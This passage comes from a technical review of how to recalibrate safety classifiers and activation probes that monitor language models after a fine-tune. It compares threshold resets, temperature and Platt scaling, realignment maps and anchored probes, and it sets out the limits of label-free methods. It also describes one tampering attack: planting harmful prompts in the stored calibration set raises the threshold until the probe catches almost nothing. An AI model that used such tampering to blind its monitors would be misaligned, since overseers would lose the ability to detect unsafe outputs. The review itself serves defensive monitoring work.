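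The gap in accuracy between the old and new tasks, which many teams check, was a poor predictor of which corrections would fail. Its correlation with the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25 for the first answer model (with an interval that includes zero) and 0.09 for the second. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 new labels better predicted the error left after correction. Afrin and Shihab also derived a test that can prove a transferred correction inadequate, but with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the inadequate ones, so 16 labels are better used to fit a temperature.

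### A calibration set with almost no safe text

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They trained it mostly on statements and tested it on 520 prompts written as harmful instructions. Here too, the inputs changed and no policy was involved.

An early version, Baszta 0.2, still ranked most kinds of harm well, with an AUROC of 0.93 for sexual content and 0.94 for self-harm. But its average score on unsafe texts in those two categories fell from about 0.8 on familiar data to between 0.2 and 0.3 on the new prompts. The researchers measured the effect by macro F1, the plain average of the five categories' F1 scores:

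| Baszta 0.2 on the new prompts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5, no correction | 0.178 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on familiar data | 0.218 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on familiar data | 0.216 |
| Thresholds chosen on the test prompts themselves | 0.603 |

The last figure is too optimistic because the thresholds were set and tested on the same prompts. For a later version, Baszta 1.0, Górski and colleagues fitted temperatures and thresholds on 172 of the prompts and tested them on the other 348. Macro F1 was 0.493 without correction, 0.603 with new thresholds, and 0.699 with temperatures and thresholds together. The 95% interval for 0.699 is wide (0.493 to 0.797) because some categories had very few examples.

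The paper's experiments do not support its conclusion that temperature scaling transfers where Platt scaling does not, because the temperatures came from the new prompts and the Platt constants from the old data. Temperature scaling also cannot improve F1 by itself when the threshold is free to move, since any threshold on the scaled scores has an equivalent on the original scores that gives the same verdicts. The extra gain must therefore come from the choice of thresholds in the search. All the published thresholds are multiples of 0.025, so the search may have been too coarse for scores bunched near zero, which a high temperature spreads out.

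A more serious problem is that 505 of the 520 prompts counted as crime and none were wholly safe. With so few counterexamples, the fit produced a temperature of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025 for crime. Safe text that the classifier had confidently passed then scored about 0.3, so the system flagged all of it. When Górski and colleagues refitted the same classifier on a mixed set of 2,297 texts, it flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but macro F1 on the harmful prompts fell to 0.496.

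An operator who labels mainly flagged or harmful outputs after a fine-tune could make the same mistake. The calibration set needs ordinary safe outputs as well.

### Re-setting a probe's threshold

An operator who needs only a predictable false-positive rate can reset the threshold using harmless prompts alone. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model, scored them with the frozen probe, and set a new threshold that at most 1% of them reached. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, the average false-positive rate on other prompts was between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. When they set the threshold with fresh harmless prompts instead, the rate was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

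The new threshold does not always bring back the old detection rate. For Mistral-7B on Aegis prompts, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair. In most of the other comparisons, detection after the repair was close to its old level or above it. The repair changes only the threshold, so the probe's probabilities are no better than they were before the repair.

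The stored prompts must resemble the traffic for which the operator set the target. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent anonymous study in which matching on harmless inputs from another population left the rate off target.

The prompts also need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest. A 1% target allows ten prompts to reach the threshold. The harmful prompts took up all ten places, which raised the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. The probe then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

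Two other repairs use live traffic, so they don't require stored prompts, but their results depend on how much of the traffic is harmful. *Quantile transfer* keeps the share of traffic above the threshold constant. If 2% of recent traffic scored above the old threshold, the new threshold is the score that 2% of traffic exceeds after the update. When 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts took up more of the fixed share and raised the threshold. On the Aegis data, the false-positive rate fell to 0.12–0.31 times its target, and detection fell to 20–23%.

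*Restandardisation* keeps the threshold and recomputes the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to rescale each entry of the hidden state. When these were recomputed from the probe's original training prompts, half of which were harmful, the false-positive rate was between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. It was between 4.7 and 24 times the target when they were recomputed from traffic that was 99% harmless. This is probably because the probe was trained with zero midway between harmful and harmless prompts. If nearly all the prompts used to recompute the mean are harmless, zero moves to the harmless average, and ordinary prompts get scores that used to indicate a borderline case.

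### Moving the activations back, or measuring them differently

*Realignment* is meant to undo the update's effect on the activations before they reach the probe. The operator runs the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and fits a map from the new hidden states to the old ones. Shire and Kim tried a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the hidden states, and a ridge map, which can be any linear map but is fitted with a penalty on large coefficients.

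Realignment kept the ranking intact in all their tests by Duan's criteria, but so did the frozen probe without any repair. The frozen threshold still failed. The table counts the cases in which the false-positive rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target:

| | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase updates | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second-phase updates | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
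| Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Duan reported that realignment repaired all 111 damaged probes in one set of tests, but judged success by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. After realigning a probe, an operator therefore has to check its false-positive rate and may have to reset the threshold.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, propose to build the probe for portability from the start. They choose a few hundred example texts as *anchors* and run them through the model. For any new text x, they join the activations of all layers into one long vector g(x) and measure its angle to each anchor's vector g(aᵢ):

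rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ).

The probe's input is the list of angles, one for each anchor. The list has the same length for every model, whatever the size or number of its layers, so a probe trained on one model can run on another. After an update, the operator passes the anchors through the new model once and needs no labels. If the update rotated all the vectors together, the angles would not change, and neither would the probe's scores. Adding the same vector to all of them would generally change the angles.

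The safety test used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with Llama Guard 3 judging each model's own responses:

| AUROC | BeaverTails prompts | ToxicChat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Anchored probe, same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchored probe trained on another model | 0.864 | 0.836 |

The last row uses the source probe that did best on the other models that had labels. Transferring a probe to an unrelated model is harder than keeping it accurate after a fine-tune, and Bakker and Louizos report that anchored probes kept more of their performance after updates than ordinary probes did. But the transfer sometimes fails. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AUROC for predicting the right answer fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

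The main measure is AUROC, which measures only ranking, so the results don't show whether an anchored probe's probabilities would stay calibrated, or a frozen threshold would still work, after an update. Until someone tests this, anchoring is better seen as a way to protect the ranking than as a substitute for recalibration.

### What unlabelled data cannot do

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new data from old labels and new unlabelled scores. Suppose every new output looks the same and gets the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of these outputs are unsafe. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method must return the same probability q. If q is 0.5, it is wrong by 0.25 in both cases, and any other value is wrong by more in one of them.

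Label-free methods therefore have to assume something about the change, and they fail when that assumption is wrong. *Batch calibration*, which Liu and colleagues also tested, averages the guard's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled items and removes that average as if it were bias. On test sets with only harmful prompts, the high average was correct, and removing it raised WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench from 0.063 to 0.306. If fine-tuning made a policy produce more unsafe responses, batch calibration would likewise remove part of a justified rise in the scores.

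Afrin and Shihab tested a method that estimates the new prevalence from unlabelled scores and applies the log-odds correction. It worked in an artificial test where they changed only the prevalence. On the real tasks, it worsened the average Brier score by 0.023 with the first answer model and 0.043 with the second, because other things besides prevalence had also changed.

They also tried weighting the old examples by their similarity to the new ones. In theory, this correction is exact if the label depends on the input in the same way as before and the old data cover the new. In practice, the questions from any two tasks were so different that no old example resembled a new one. The weights were therefore nearly equal and changed nothing. Leong's conformal abstention layer failed for the same reason.

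For probes, the most relevant result comes from the anonymous study of image-and-text models summarised by Shire and Kim. Re-centring a probe's scores using unlabelled inputs corrected a shift common to all the scores. But the study also proves that no adjustment computed from unlabelled scores alone can calibrate the probe after every possible model update. Stored harmless prompts avoid this limit for the false-positive rate because their labels are already known.

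### Choosing a repair

The best way to choose a fix is to label a small sample from the fine-tuned model and check whether the classifier still ranks unsafe cases above safe ones. If it does, and the operator only blocks or passes outputs, a new threshold is enough. Setting one for a probe on prompts takes a single run over stored harmless prompts, while a guard on responses requires new responses that people have judged safe.

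An operator who uses the scores as probabilities, for example to estimate how much harm gets through, has to recalibrate on labelled safe and unsafe examples. A probe on prompts can again reuse stored labels. For responses, a random sample may contain too few unsafe outputs, since 100 outputs at a prevalence of 1% include one on average. Sampling more heavily from the higher scores helps, provided the calibration formula has the right shape. With a few dozen labels, temperature scaling is safer than Platt scaling unless prevalence has clearly changed. If it has, the operator can fix a at 1 and fit only b, which also leaves a single constant to estimate.

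If the ranking has deteriorated, the operator has to refit or replace the classifier, then set a new threshold and check calibration again.

A more radical option is to drop the frozen classifier and have the policy assess its own outputs, so that the assessor changes with every adaptation. The developer can then train both abilities together, and no probe depends on outdated activations. Besides the drawbacks for which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues rejected this design, changes in calibration would be harder to trace. A frozen guard's scores can change only because the text has changed, whereas a self-assessing policy may have changed its responses, its scoring or both. The operator could separate the two by having each version of the policy score the same stored, labelled exchanges, but would have to repeat this after every adaptation.
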